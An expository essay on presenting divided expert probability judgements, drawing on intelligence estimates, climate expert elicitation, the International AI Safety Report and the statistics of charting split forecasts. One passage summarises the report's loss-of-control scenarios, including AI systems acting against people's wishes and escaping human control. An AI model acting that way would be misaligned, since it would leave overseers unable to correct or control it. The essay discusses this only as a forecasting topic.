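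The number of footnotes isn't a good measure of disagreement either. Carlin writes that analysts rarely agree on anything, but their superiors hate to seem difficult, so agencies sometimes keep quiet and hope INR will object for them. A single INR footnote could stand for one doubtful agency or for five. The main text can also hide the director's opinion. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, wrote in 1987 that his late boss, William Casey, had more than once approved an estimate that Casey himself disagreed with.

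### Rules for likelihood and confidence

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. The act requires the Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to ensure that agencies carry out alternative analysis where appropriate. In alternative analysis, analysts deliberately challenge a conclusion or try to explain the evidence another way. The act also requires regular checks that finished reports express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and include alternatives.

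Alternative analysis has its own problems. In 1976 the CIA had let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet strategy. The members were hardliners and reached hardline conclusions. As with the XPT's overall median, the result depended heavily on who was invited. The Wilson Center notes that scholars usually treat the episode as an example of politicised intelligence.

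The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has roughly the official vocabulary that Kent had given up on.

| Directive 203 | Range | Nearest phrase on Kent's chart | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | None | |
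| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

The same word can therefore mean different things in an old estimate and a new one. Kent would have called an 85% chance "probable", while an analyst today would have to call it "very likely". Today's scale would also be awkward for AI risk. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3%, which would become "almost no chance", though most people wouldn't describe a 3% risk of extinction that way. The superforecasters' 0.38% falls below its lowest range.

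Directive 203 separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning. To stop readers confusing the two, it forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. Lohn's share for ignorance draws a similar distinction between likelihood and confidence.

Analysts should also name indicators that would change their judgement, which are similar to what AI forecasters call cruxes. They should tell the officials they write for about significant differences between agencies. The rule about these differences is a single sentence in a paragraph on changes in judgement, and it doesn't specify where a difference should appear or how much explanation it needs.

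ODNI has amended the directive at least twice since August 2022. One amendment made an independent ombuds responsible for complaints about biased analysis, and another required annual training. Neither changed the probability scale. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* has since called for a new one.

### Abbottabad: from 30% to 95%

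In the spring of 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Analysts had followed a courier there and had seen a tall man walking in the garden, but they had no photograph of his face. President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send soldiers into Pakistan without its consent.

Obama's advisers gave him numerical probabilities that bin Laden was in the compound, which is unusual in intelligence, and their estimates were far apart. The CIA officer leading the search was about 95% sure, and others on the team said around 80%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and some of the people asked to challenge the evidence went as low as 40% or 30%. Morell explained that analysts with recent successes against al-Qaeda were more confident than those who remembered the failure over Iraq. He also told Obama that the circumstantial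 case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in the compound.

According to Mark Bowden's book *The Finish* (2012), Obama ended the discussion by calling the odds fifty-fifty. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. Obama later told Bowden that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser criticised this reasoning in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015). They argue that a range of probabilities can always be reduced to one number without losing anything the immediate decision depends on. They say Obama should have averaged the estimates, giving more weight to any he trusted more. Disagreement among the advisers did not justify moving to 50%, which is itself a definite estimate and was lower than most of those he had heard.

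Accounts of the meetings don't show how many people gave each figure, so the true average is unknown. If five advisers had said 30%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, the mean would be 61% and the geometric mean of odds would be 67%. Suppose a raid on the wrong house would do as much harm as capturing or killing bin Laden would do good. The raid would then be worth ordering at any probability above 50% that bin Laden was there. An estimate of 61% would clearly favor the raid, but at exactly 50% the president would have no reason to choose either way. Obama ordered the raid anyway, so rounding down to 50% did no harm in this case.

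Friedman and Zeckhauser want "confidence" to mean how far an estimate might move if more information came in, which helps a president decide whether to act now or wait. Obama, for example, could have waited for another month of surveillance, but bin Laden might have heard of the search and left.

Their argument about averaging is right for the decision, provided that the estimates are honest, which is less certain for the lowest ones. People told to look for weaknesses in a case may report a number that reflects their task, and some of the caution left over from Iraq had nothing to do with the evidence from Abbottabad. Obama could correct for both because he knew who had given each estimate, which an average alone would not have told him. Finding bin Laden there doesn't show whose estimate was best, since an event with a 60% chance happens more often than not.

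### COVID-19: a position for each agency

When President Joe Biden asked the intelligence agencies in 2021 how the COVID-19 pandemic had begun, they published their positions separately and gave no pooled figure. They agreed that China hadn't developed the virus as a biological weapon but disagreed about whether the first human infection came from an animal or a laboratory-related incident.

| Date | Natural exposure | Laboratory | Undecided |
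|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies, low confidence | FBI, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | FBI, moderate; Energy Department, low | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | No change announced | CIA joins, low confidence | One agency |

This is much more informative than "the agencies are divided". But it gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether an agency that favours one explanation thinks it is 55% or 90% likely. People can also easily mistake "low confidence", which describes the evidence, for a low probability.

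Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council assessed "with low confidence" that natural exposure was the most likely cause of COVID-19, according to the 2021 public summary. In 2025 the CIA announced, also with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. Both statements combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids.

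The press mostly reported on agencies that changed their positions. The Wall Street Journal revealed the Energy Department's shift toward a laboratory origin in February 2023, and the CIA's shift made headlines around the world in January 2025. Better reports mentioned that both agencies had low confidence in their conclusions, and that the CIA had reinterpreted existing evidence without major new intelligence. Agencies that kept their positions made no news, so someone who followed the headlines would have heard about the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA, but could easily have missed that the council and four agencies leaned the other way.

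A hypothetical calculation shows how little these changes could matter overall. Suppose that every body favouring an explanation gives it 60% and every undecided body gives each explanation 50%. The average probability of a laboratory origin across the nine bodies is then 45.6% in 2021 and 47.8% in 2025, a rise of about two points, even though two of the most famous agencies changed their positions. Neither figure is a good estimate of where the virus came from, because the agencies share much of their evidence and nobody knows their real probabilities. But a pooled figure would have helped readers see how small the overall shift may have been.

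Readers could also choose whichever agency they liked. Supporters of the laboratory theory cited the FBI and later the CIA, and its opponents cited the larger number of agencies on the other side. In April 2025 the Trump administration put up The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". It presented as settled what the CIA had endorsed with low confidence three months before. (German newspapers had reported in March that Germany's foreign intelligence service put the chance of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95% back in 2020. At least that gave readers a number to argue about.)

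By 2026 the argument had moved to the agencies themselves. In June the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported an accusation by Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, against Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist during the pandemic. In November the campaign group U.S. Right to Know published *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026), in which a retired officer argues that the intelligence reports stay readable after redaction, so the Office of the Director of National Intelligence could release more of them. If that is correct, the public could see why the agencies disagree as well as which side each is on.

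### Dissent in 2025 and 2026

A dispute over Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, showed that a published disagreement can end badly for the people who write it down. In March 2025, President Donald Trump used a wartime law to deport alleged members, arguing that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. In an April memorandum, the National Intelligence Council wrote that the government probably wasn't directing it. FBI analysts agreed with most of the memorandum but thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members reach the United States. This partial dissent was closer to Trump's position but didn't fully support it.

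The memorandum became public in May, and Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy the same month. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome judgement. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that analysts have been learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that only silence protects their jobs.

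Curlee's argument concerns a whole workforce, and outsiders can't easily check it because unwritten dissents leave no record. If it is right, though, readers can no longer assume that the agencies agree when an estimate has no footnotes. Anonymity, which the Philadelphia Fed offers its forecasters, would protect analysts better, but it would also hide which dissenters have special expertise, the information that the Iraq white paper left out.

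The council has also had trouble finding staff. In November 2026, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend analysts to the council under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton. The same month, Banco and Landay's *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (2026) described delays, and in some cases temporary stops, in sharing intelligence with Congress and across the government. The dissents that analysts do write may therefore reach fewer of the people who need them.

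## Assessment reports in climate science and AI: showing experts separately and rating agreement

Climate scientists also write assessments for governments, and they have tried more ways of handling disagreement than the intelligence agencies have. Some researchers interview experts one at a time and publish every answer. The United Nations' climate panel grades how much scientists agree. Others pool the experts' answers but give more weight to people who do well on a test. The main international assessment of AI describes disagreement about the risk of losing control of AI only in words, and uses none of these methods for it.

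### Sixteen experts in sixteen rows

*Subjective judgements by climate experts* (Morgan and Keith, 1995) reports interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. In one question, Morgan and Keith asked each scientist for a whole probability distribution for climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. These distributions are much like the density forecasts that economists give the Philadelphia Fed.

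Morgan's 2014 slides, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, use a colleague's drive to the airport to explain the technique. The interviewer asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, because people who name a best estimate first tend to stay too close to it. The colleague says the drive could take 45 minutes at most, then remembers a trip that took 60, and settles on 65. In most of his interviews, Morgan also brought a junior colleague who had just reviewed the research and could mention studies that contradicted an expert's answer. More often than not, the expert knew the study and explained why they didn't trust it.

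Morgan and Keith drew each expert's distribution for climate sensitivity as a separate row in a chart, with a line for the full range, a box for the middle half and dots for the best estimate and the mean. Fifteen of the sixteen rows look fairly similar, with centres at roughly 2 to 4°C, and the other is a short bar well below 1°C.

Averaging would have hidden that expert's view almost completely. If the 15 had all centred their distributions on 2.8°C and the outlier on 0.3°C, the mean of the 16 would be 2.6°C, which looks like ordinary agreement. The outlier also had a different idea of how the climate works. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the planet by a little over 1°C, and most scientists expect more because warming causes other changes that amplify it, such as extra water vapour. Someone confident of a figure well below 1°C must think the climate's responses reduce the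 warming overall.

Later evidence weighs heavily against the outlier's view. In 2021 the UN's climate panel put climate sensitivity very likely between 2 and 5°C. Although outliers are sometimes right, showing the experts separately let readers discard a view completely if they found it wrong, whereas an equal-weight average would have always given it a sixteenth of the weight.

The other 15 may also have agreed less than the chart suggests. When Morgan and Keith asked about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, a closely related quantity, the answers varied much more. Scientists had been discussing climate sensitivity for years and all knew the usual range, which may have made their answers about it more similar. In a similar study of forests in 2001, experts sometimes disagreed about whether climate change would increase or reduce the carbon that forests store, so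 their average could be near zero, a result that perhaps none of them expected.

Millner, Calel and colleagues point out in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty* that expert elicitation assumes an expert's knowledge fits into a probability distribution. If it doesn't, each expert's reported distribution makes them look surer than they are.

### When to leave judgements uncombined

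Keith argued in 1996 that analysts often shouldn't combine experts' judgements. An equally weighted average treats the share of experts who hold a view as the chance that the view is correct. But interviewers choose experts to cover the main schools of thought, so the shares partly reflect who was invited, as they did in the XPT.

Keith proposed repeating the analysis with each expert's numbers instead of averaging them. If the analyses all lead to the same height for a sea wall, for example, no average is needed. Otherwise, the people paying for the wall should know that their choice depends on which expert they believe.

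Morgan, Keith and others gave similar advice in a 2009 guide for the US government's Climate Change Science Program (CCSP). They wrote that the pooling rule makes little difference when experts' distributions overlap a lot, but that when schools of thought barely overlap, it is often best to analyse each school separately. Morgan made the same case in 2014, in the slides and in the article they draw on, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*. Morgan warns that if experts rely on very different models of the science, a combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment".

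Both versions of the argument assume that experts have different models of how the system works. If 16 people misread the same thermometer in different directions, averaging their readings cancels much of the error. But if one scientist thinks the climate amplifies warming and another thinks it dampens warming, the average of their estimates describes a climate that neither believes in.

The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate seem to meet this condition, since only one side expected things to go well by default. That is a good reason not to treat their average as a finding, though readers can still combine the estimates using their own weights.

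Morgan also says that analysts should never feed combined distributions into a non-linear model, one whose output doesn't change in proportion to its inputs. This is too strict when only one input is uncertain, because averaging the experts' whole distributions and then running the model gives the same expected result as running the model for each expert and averaging the results.

When a risk estimate combines several inputs, averaging experts' answers to each one can distort the result. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI becomes able to take over and a 50% chance that it then would, while a skeptic gives 10% and 1%. Their overall probabilities are 45% and 0.1%, which average about 23%. Averaging each step first gives 50% and 25.5%, which multiply to only about 13%. The second method mixes one person's opinion of what AI will be able to do with the other's opinion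 of what it would try to do, although each person's two answers probably came from a single picture of AI.

### Grading evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, grades its findings under rules from 2010 rather than listing each author's view separately. Its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge how much confidence a finding deserves, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If they can also put a probability on the finding, they express it in a fixed vocabulary.

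| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. They differ from the ranges US intelligence analysts use, in which "likely" stops at 80%. Still, any fixed scale is better than none. Morgan's slides include a small test in which members of a committee that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of 10,000.

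The panel's probabilities rest partly on expert judgement, even when they look like computer output. In its 2013 report, the panel described the range covering 90% of model results for warming late this century as only "likely", to allow for errors the models might share. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, use the panel's treatment of these models to argue that expert judgement should be central to local projections too.

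Rating agreement separately distinguishes groups of experts whose mean forecasts are about the same. The ten forecasters who all say 10% would get "limited evidence, high agreement", and the ten who are split between 0.1% and 20% would get "limited evidence, low agreement". But readers can't tell from "low agreement" whether the experts form two camps or are scattered, or how far apart they are. The panel's summaries for policymakers also tend to print only the confidence level, and "medium confidence" can mean either limited evidence with high agreement or robust evidence with low agreement.

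There is also some evidence that writing by committee makes experts too sure. In 2005 Morgan, Keith and a colleague interviewed 24 specialists about aerosols, fine particles in the air that mostly cool the planet. Two years later the IPCC published its own 90% range for the size of the effect. By CCSP's comparison, 13 of the 24 had given a lower bound clearly below the IPCC's, and seven had given an upper bound above the IPCC's. The IPCC had newer research, which could have justified its narrower range. However, people's ranges are usually too narrow, and the IPCC's own guidance warned authors that groups tend to converge on a value and become overconfident in it.

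### Two treatments of the ice sheets

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending mainly on emissions. This range left out any rapid increase in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The panel said so next to the numbers, adding that the upper end could be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the flow increased in step with temperature, and that it couldn't exclude larger values.

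Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton University, and three colleagues criticised this approach in the journal *Science* the same year. They argued that the drive for consensus draws attention to the outcomes scientists can agree on, which get a number that policymakers remember. Scientists disagreed about the collapse of an ice sheet, which got a caveat instead of a number. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the panel to describe extreme possibilities and its authors' disagreements more fully.

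Anyone who read the panel's whole table would have seen the caveat, but a reader who remembered only "18 to 59 centimetres" would have taken 59 for the worst case. The caveat was about as easy to overlook as a dissenting footnote in an intelligence estimate.

Twelve years later, Oppenheimer co-wrote a study, led by the University of Bristol glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, that pooled experts' judgements about the same ice sheets. Twenty-two experts estimated how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 with warming of 2°C and of 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Bamber and his colleagues then added the contributions from other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of seawater as it warms.

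| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets: median | Ice sheets: 95th percentile | Total rise: median | Total rise: 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm | 69 cm | 36–126 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm | 111 cm | 62–238 cm |

The experts' answers did not count equally. Roger Cooke, a co-author, had developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on test questions. They answer these before the real questions. The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers but the experts don't. For each question, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and the 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time.

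The expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone with honest ranges would do at least this badly by chance. With N questions, one computes

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where the sᵢ are the shares of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals and the pᵢ are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts the result into a probability. The table shows three invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

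| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 6, 4, 5, 5 | 0.00001 |

An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so nobody can do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. If A, B and C are equally precise, A gets about 90% of the weight, B about 10% and C practically none. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the individual ones, so a few experts can largely determine it.

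Weighting experts by their performance seems to work. In 26 of 33 studies that used the method after 2006, performance weights did better than equal weights on test questions that analysts had not used to set the weights. Some decision scientists still doubt that such weighting is a good idea, according to CCSP.

Pooling gave coastal planners a single distribution to use in flood calculations, and that distribution included the danger the panel had left out of its numbers in 2007. In the hotter scenario, it gave a 5% chance that the sea would rise by more than 2.38 metres. Pooling can therefore preserve extreme views, because an average of whole distributions keeps them in its tail as long as the experts who hold them get some weight.

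The pooled distribution doesn't show which experts' judgments produced the tail, though. The 5% chance that the ice sheets alone add more than 178 centimetres could mean that every expert considered this unlikely but possible. It could also mean that experts with a tenth of the weight gave it a 50% chance, while the rest ruled it out. In the second case, a planner would want to know the minority's reasons.

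In its 2021 report, the IPCC separated better-understood processes from disputed ones when projecting sea level. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. Drawing partly on Bamber's study, it also stated, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres.

That study could weight experts by their performance on test questions because scientists measure ice sheets all the time, which provides plenty of questions about the same ice. Someone who is realistic about recent measurements could still be wrong about 2100, but the link is reasonable. AI forecasters could take a similar test on benchmark scores, where the answers arrive within months, but it is much less clear whether the results would help in judging their forecasts of extinction. Short-range accuracy and long-range concern were almost uncorrelated in the XPT, so weighting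 participants by accuracy might not have changed the pooled estimate much.

### What the International AI Safety Report tells its readers

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a group led by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise the group. The second and latest full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out in February 2026.

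Its section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly", according to the section. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. The section gives no probability and no estimate of how many experts hold each view.

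This section gives readers a fair amount of information that a median would leave out. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and how people will deploy them. They cite work by both sides, so readers can look up the arguments. They also state that current systems can't cause a loss of control, although that judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025. At the time, the length of tasks that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and METR has since found that it was doubling about twice as fast.

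The size of the disagreement is harder to tell. "Implausible" and "sufficiently likely" to merit attention aren't tied to probability ranges, and the two positions might not conflict, because a person who puts the risk at 1% could agree with both. The same wording would fit a field split between 0.1% and 20%, a field split between 1% and 5%, or a large majority with a few dissenters. Using the IPCC's scheme, the authors could have added that agreement is low and the evidence limited, but not how far apart the experts are.

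The same edition does include numerical forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute. But the contributors would have had difficulty agreeing on a probability of catastrophe. They include Bengio and Hinton, who both appear on public p(doom) lists, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using such figures for policy. Morgan and Keith's method would have suited this group better than a consensus figure, because each person could have given a number, or a reason for refusing, without having to persuade the others.

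The executive summary, which is the part busy officials are most likely to read, also omits the disagreement. It says that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs, but its paragraph on loss of control only defines the scenarios, says that current systems aren't capable enough and describes recent progress. At least one outside summary included the disagreement. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, written for readers interested in technology law, reported that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely, and it had no median to quote instead.

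## Charts for split probability estimates

The scale of the axis matters as much as the type of chart. Morgan and Keith charted each of their 16 climate scientists in a separate row, but ESPAI's outlook question had 2,704 answers. Larger surveys need a more compact chart, and some standard ones can make a split group look as if it broadly agrees.

### One set of answers in six charts

Suppose 40 forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

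| Estimate | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Half of the respondents answer 0.3% or less and half answer 10% or more. The mean is 12.05%, the median is 5.15%, and the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.1% and 20%.

The simplest chart shows the mean with an error bar. It is easy to misread because the bar can stand for different things.

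| What the bar shows | Range | Forecasters inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | −2.1% to 26.2% | 32 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 7.7% to 16.4% | 4 |
| Standard error of the mean | 9.8% to 14.3% | 4 |

The standard deviation measures the spread of the answers, although here its bar includes impossible negative probabilities. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. Like the confidence bands in ESPAI's timeline chart, it shows only how precisely the survey estimates the mean. Nobody answered about 12%, but a reader who mistook the standard error for the spread would think nearly everyone had.

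The error bars in Grace and colleagues' bar charts of ESPAI's means and medians show standard errors. The outlook question had a mean of 9%, so its standard error could be at most 0.55 percentage points, even if every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%. The caption identifies the error bars correctly, but many readers won't know what a standard error is. An expert interviewed for *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) said that people who see a value with uncertainty around it often can't tell whether it shows the full range of results or a statistical summary.

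A box plot has a box from the 25th to the 75th percentile, a line at the median, and whiskers that extend to the furthest answers that don't count as outliers. For the 40 forecasters, the line is at 5.15%, in the middle of the gap. Eighteen of their answers could move into that gap, nine on each side of the median at matching distances from it, without changing the box plot, because percentiles don't show whether answers are clustered.

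Montalcini and Rousseeuw (2025) explain in *The bixplot* that the box plot's design assumes a single peak. Their alternative, the bixplot, tests for separate clusters and draws a box for each. Among penguins on Dream Island, it found two clusters of bill lengths that were less clear in a violin plot. On Biscoe Island, where the penguins also belonged to two species, it found only one cluster, so a single box doesn't prove that there is only one group.

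A histogram shows how many answers fall in each range, or bin. With bins ten percentage points wide, its shape here depends on where the software puts answers of exactly 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. By default, the Python library NumPy puts them in the higher bin, and the statistics language R puts them in the lower one.

| Software | 0–10% | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30–40% | 40–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
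| NumPy | 20 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| R | 24 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

NumPy's histogram has a second hump at 20–30%, while R's never rises again after the first bin.

A violin plot is a smoothed histogram drawn symmetrically around a central line. The software replaces each answer with a small bell curve and adds the curves. For these answers, R's standard rule gives each curve a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. The total falls to 46% of its peak height for answers around 15% and rises only to 48% of it for answers of 20%, so the second camp is barely visible. *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions* (2019) reports a similar problem with R's violin plots, which showed two peaks only with particular settings.

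A dot plot shows each person's answer as one dot and stacks identical answers, so it needs no bins or smoothing. The gap between 0.3% and 10% is visible, but on an ordinary percentage axis the 20 lowest dots crowd together at the left edge.

A cumulative curve shows, for each value, the share of people who gave that answer or a lower one. Here it climbs to 50% of people by an estimate of 0.3%, stays flat until 10% because nobody gave an answer in between, and reaches 100% of people at an estimate of 40%. Readers can find any percentile on the curve, but they have to know that a steep section means many similar answers.

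### How the axis creates and removes humps

The next table shows how far apart three pairs of estimates would be on an axis 10 cm long.

| Axis | 0.01% and 1% | 30% and 70% | 90% and 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0% to 100% | 0.1 cm | 4 cm | 1 cm |
| Logarithmic, 0.001% to 100% | 4 cm | 0.7 cm | 0.1 cm |
| Log-odds, 0.001% to 99.999% | 2 cm | 0.7 cm | 2 cm |

A linear axis puts 0.01% and 1% almost on top of each other, although they differ by a factor of 100. A logarithmic axis separates them but puts 30% and 70% close together. It also nearly merges 90% and 99.9%, which imply very different chances of survival (1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000). A log-odds axis spreads out estimates near 0% and near 100% equally.

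A linear axis suits readers comparing expected harm, because a rise from 30% to 70% adds about 40 times as much expected harm as a rise from 0.01% to 1%. A logarithmic or log-odds axis suits readers checking whether the risk exceeds a small threshold, such as the level at which a cheap precaution becomes worthwhile.

Changing the axis also changes the heights of a smoothed curve. Let f(p) be the density of answers at probability p, and let x = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log odds. Then

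dx/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

A narrow slice contains the same people on either axis, so if g is the density on the log-odds axis, g(x)dx = f(p)dp. Therefore

g(x) = f(p) · p(1 − p).

If answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their density is flat on a probability axis. On a log-odds axis, the density at probability p is p(1 − p), which peaks at 50%.

The rule can also turn one peak into two. For example, half of a group's estimates might be spread evenly between 0% and 0.2%, and the other half evenly between 0% and 40%.

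| Probability | Density, linear axis | Density, log-odds axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 251.25 | 0.025 |
| Just below 0.2% | 251.25 | 0.50 |
| Just above 0.2% | 1.25 | 0.0025 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 0.30 |

The linear density has one peak, at the left edge, while the log-odds density peaks at 0.2% and again at 40%. Whether a group's opinions have "two humps" therefore depends partly on the axis. Applying R's smoothing rule to the 40 forecasters' log odds also turns their faint second bump into a clear hump.

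The cumulative shares are the same whatever axis the chart uses. Half of the 40 forecasters answer 0.3% or less, and nobody answers between 0.3% and 10%. Reporting those shares is safer than saying that opinion has two peaks.

### Zeros and round numbers

Logarithmic and log-odds axes cannot show a forecast of exactly 0%. Seven XPT participants gave that answer for extinction through AI, and ten gave it for extinction through nuclear war. Grilo (2024) argues in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that nobody can be infinitely confident of humanity's survival, but supposes that these forecasters meant the risk was astronomically low.

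A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so a separate column labelled "exactly 0%" keeps people who gave that answer on the chart. Replacing their answers with an arbitrary tiny number, such as one in a trillion, would stretch the axis and create a cluster that isn't in the data.

Popular round answers such as 5%, 10% and 50% create false peaks in a histogram with narrow bins, because someone who says 5% doesn't necessarily belong to a different camp from someone who says 10%. Wide bins remove these peaks but can also hide real gaps. It helps to put bin edges between popular answers, for example at 7% and 15%, and to check whether the peaks remain when the bin width changes.

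Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that smoothed curves tend to hide sudden jumps in the data. They often prefer a quantile dot plot, which uses a fixed number of dots to represent equal shares of the data. With 20 dots, each would represent about 135 of the 2,704 ESPAI respondents.

### Testing for two clusters and measuring polarisation

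Hartigan's dip test, published in 1985, checks whether answers are compatible with a single hump. The cumulative curve of a one-humped distribution gets steeper until the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the actual cumulative curve, F, and the closest one-humped curve, G:

D = min over G of [max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|].

If five forecasters say 0.1% and five say 20%, their cumulative curve jumps from 0 to 0.5 at 0.1% and from 0.5 to 1 at 20%. The cumulative curve of a one-humped distribution can jump only at the distribution's peak. If it jumps at 0.1%, it must be continuous at 20%, where the closest fit is a value of 0.75. That is 0.25 above the forecasters' curve just before 20% and 0.25 below it just after, so the dip is 0.25, the highest possible value.

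Software compares the dip with the dips of random samples from an evenly spread distribution. About one in ten random samples of 100 people has a dip above 0.047. Mächler explains in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that this threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it is about 0.075 for 40 people and 0.009 for 2,704.

Those random samples contain no round numbers, so the test is unreliable for surveys, where many people give round answers. Because a one-humped curve can jump only once, the dip is always at least half the share of people who gave the second most popular answer. Among the 40 forecasters, 20% answered 0.1% and another 20% answered 20%, so the dip must be at least 0.10. It is exactly 0.10 on the linear axis, where the test therefore detects only the rounding, and about 0.13 on the log-odds axis. In a survey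 of 2,704 people, if a tenth gave the second most popular answer, the dip would be at least 0.05, far above the threshold, even if opinion had only one real cluster.

In small samples, real clusters can instead go undetected. With three people or fewer, the dip always has the same value, according to the documentation of the R package diptest. By default, Montalcini and Rousseeuw don't look for clusters among fewer than 30 data points, which would rule out the XPT's 29 AI experts and the 22 forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate.

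An index of polarisation measures how far a group is split instead of testing whether it is. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed one in 1994. In one version, people with the same answer form a group, πᵢ is the share of people in group i, xᵢ is their answer, and the index is

Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ² πⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

| Ten forecasters | Index, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Five at 0.1%, five at 20% | 5.0 |
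| Nine at 0.1%, one at 20% | 1.8 |
| Two at each of five evenly spaced answers from 0.1% to 20% | 1.6 |
| All at 10% | 0 |

The index distinguishes two equal camps from a lone outlier and from scattered opinions. But if the first ten people gave ten slightly different answers, five near 0.1% and five near 20%, the index would fall from 5.0 to about 1.0, because each person would count as a separate group. So the analyst must decide which answers are close enough to combine, and in a small sample that decision can determine the result.

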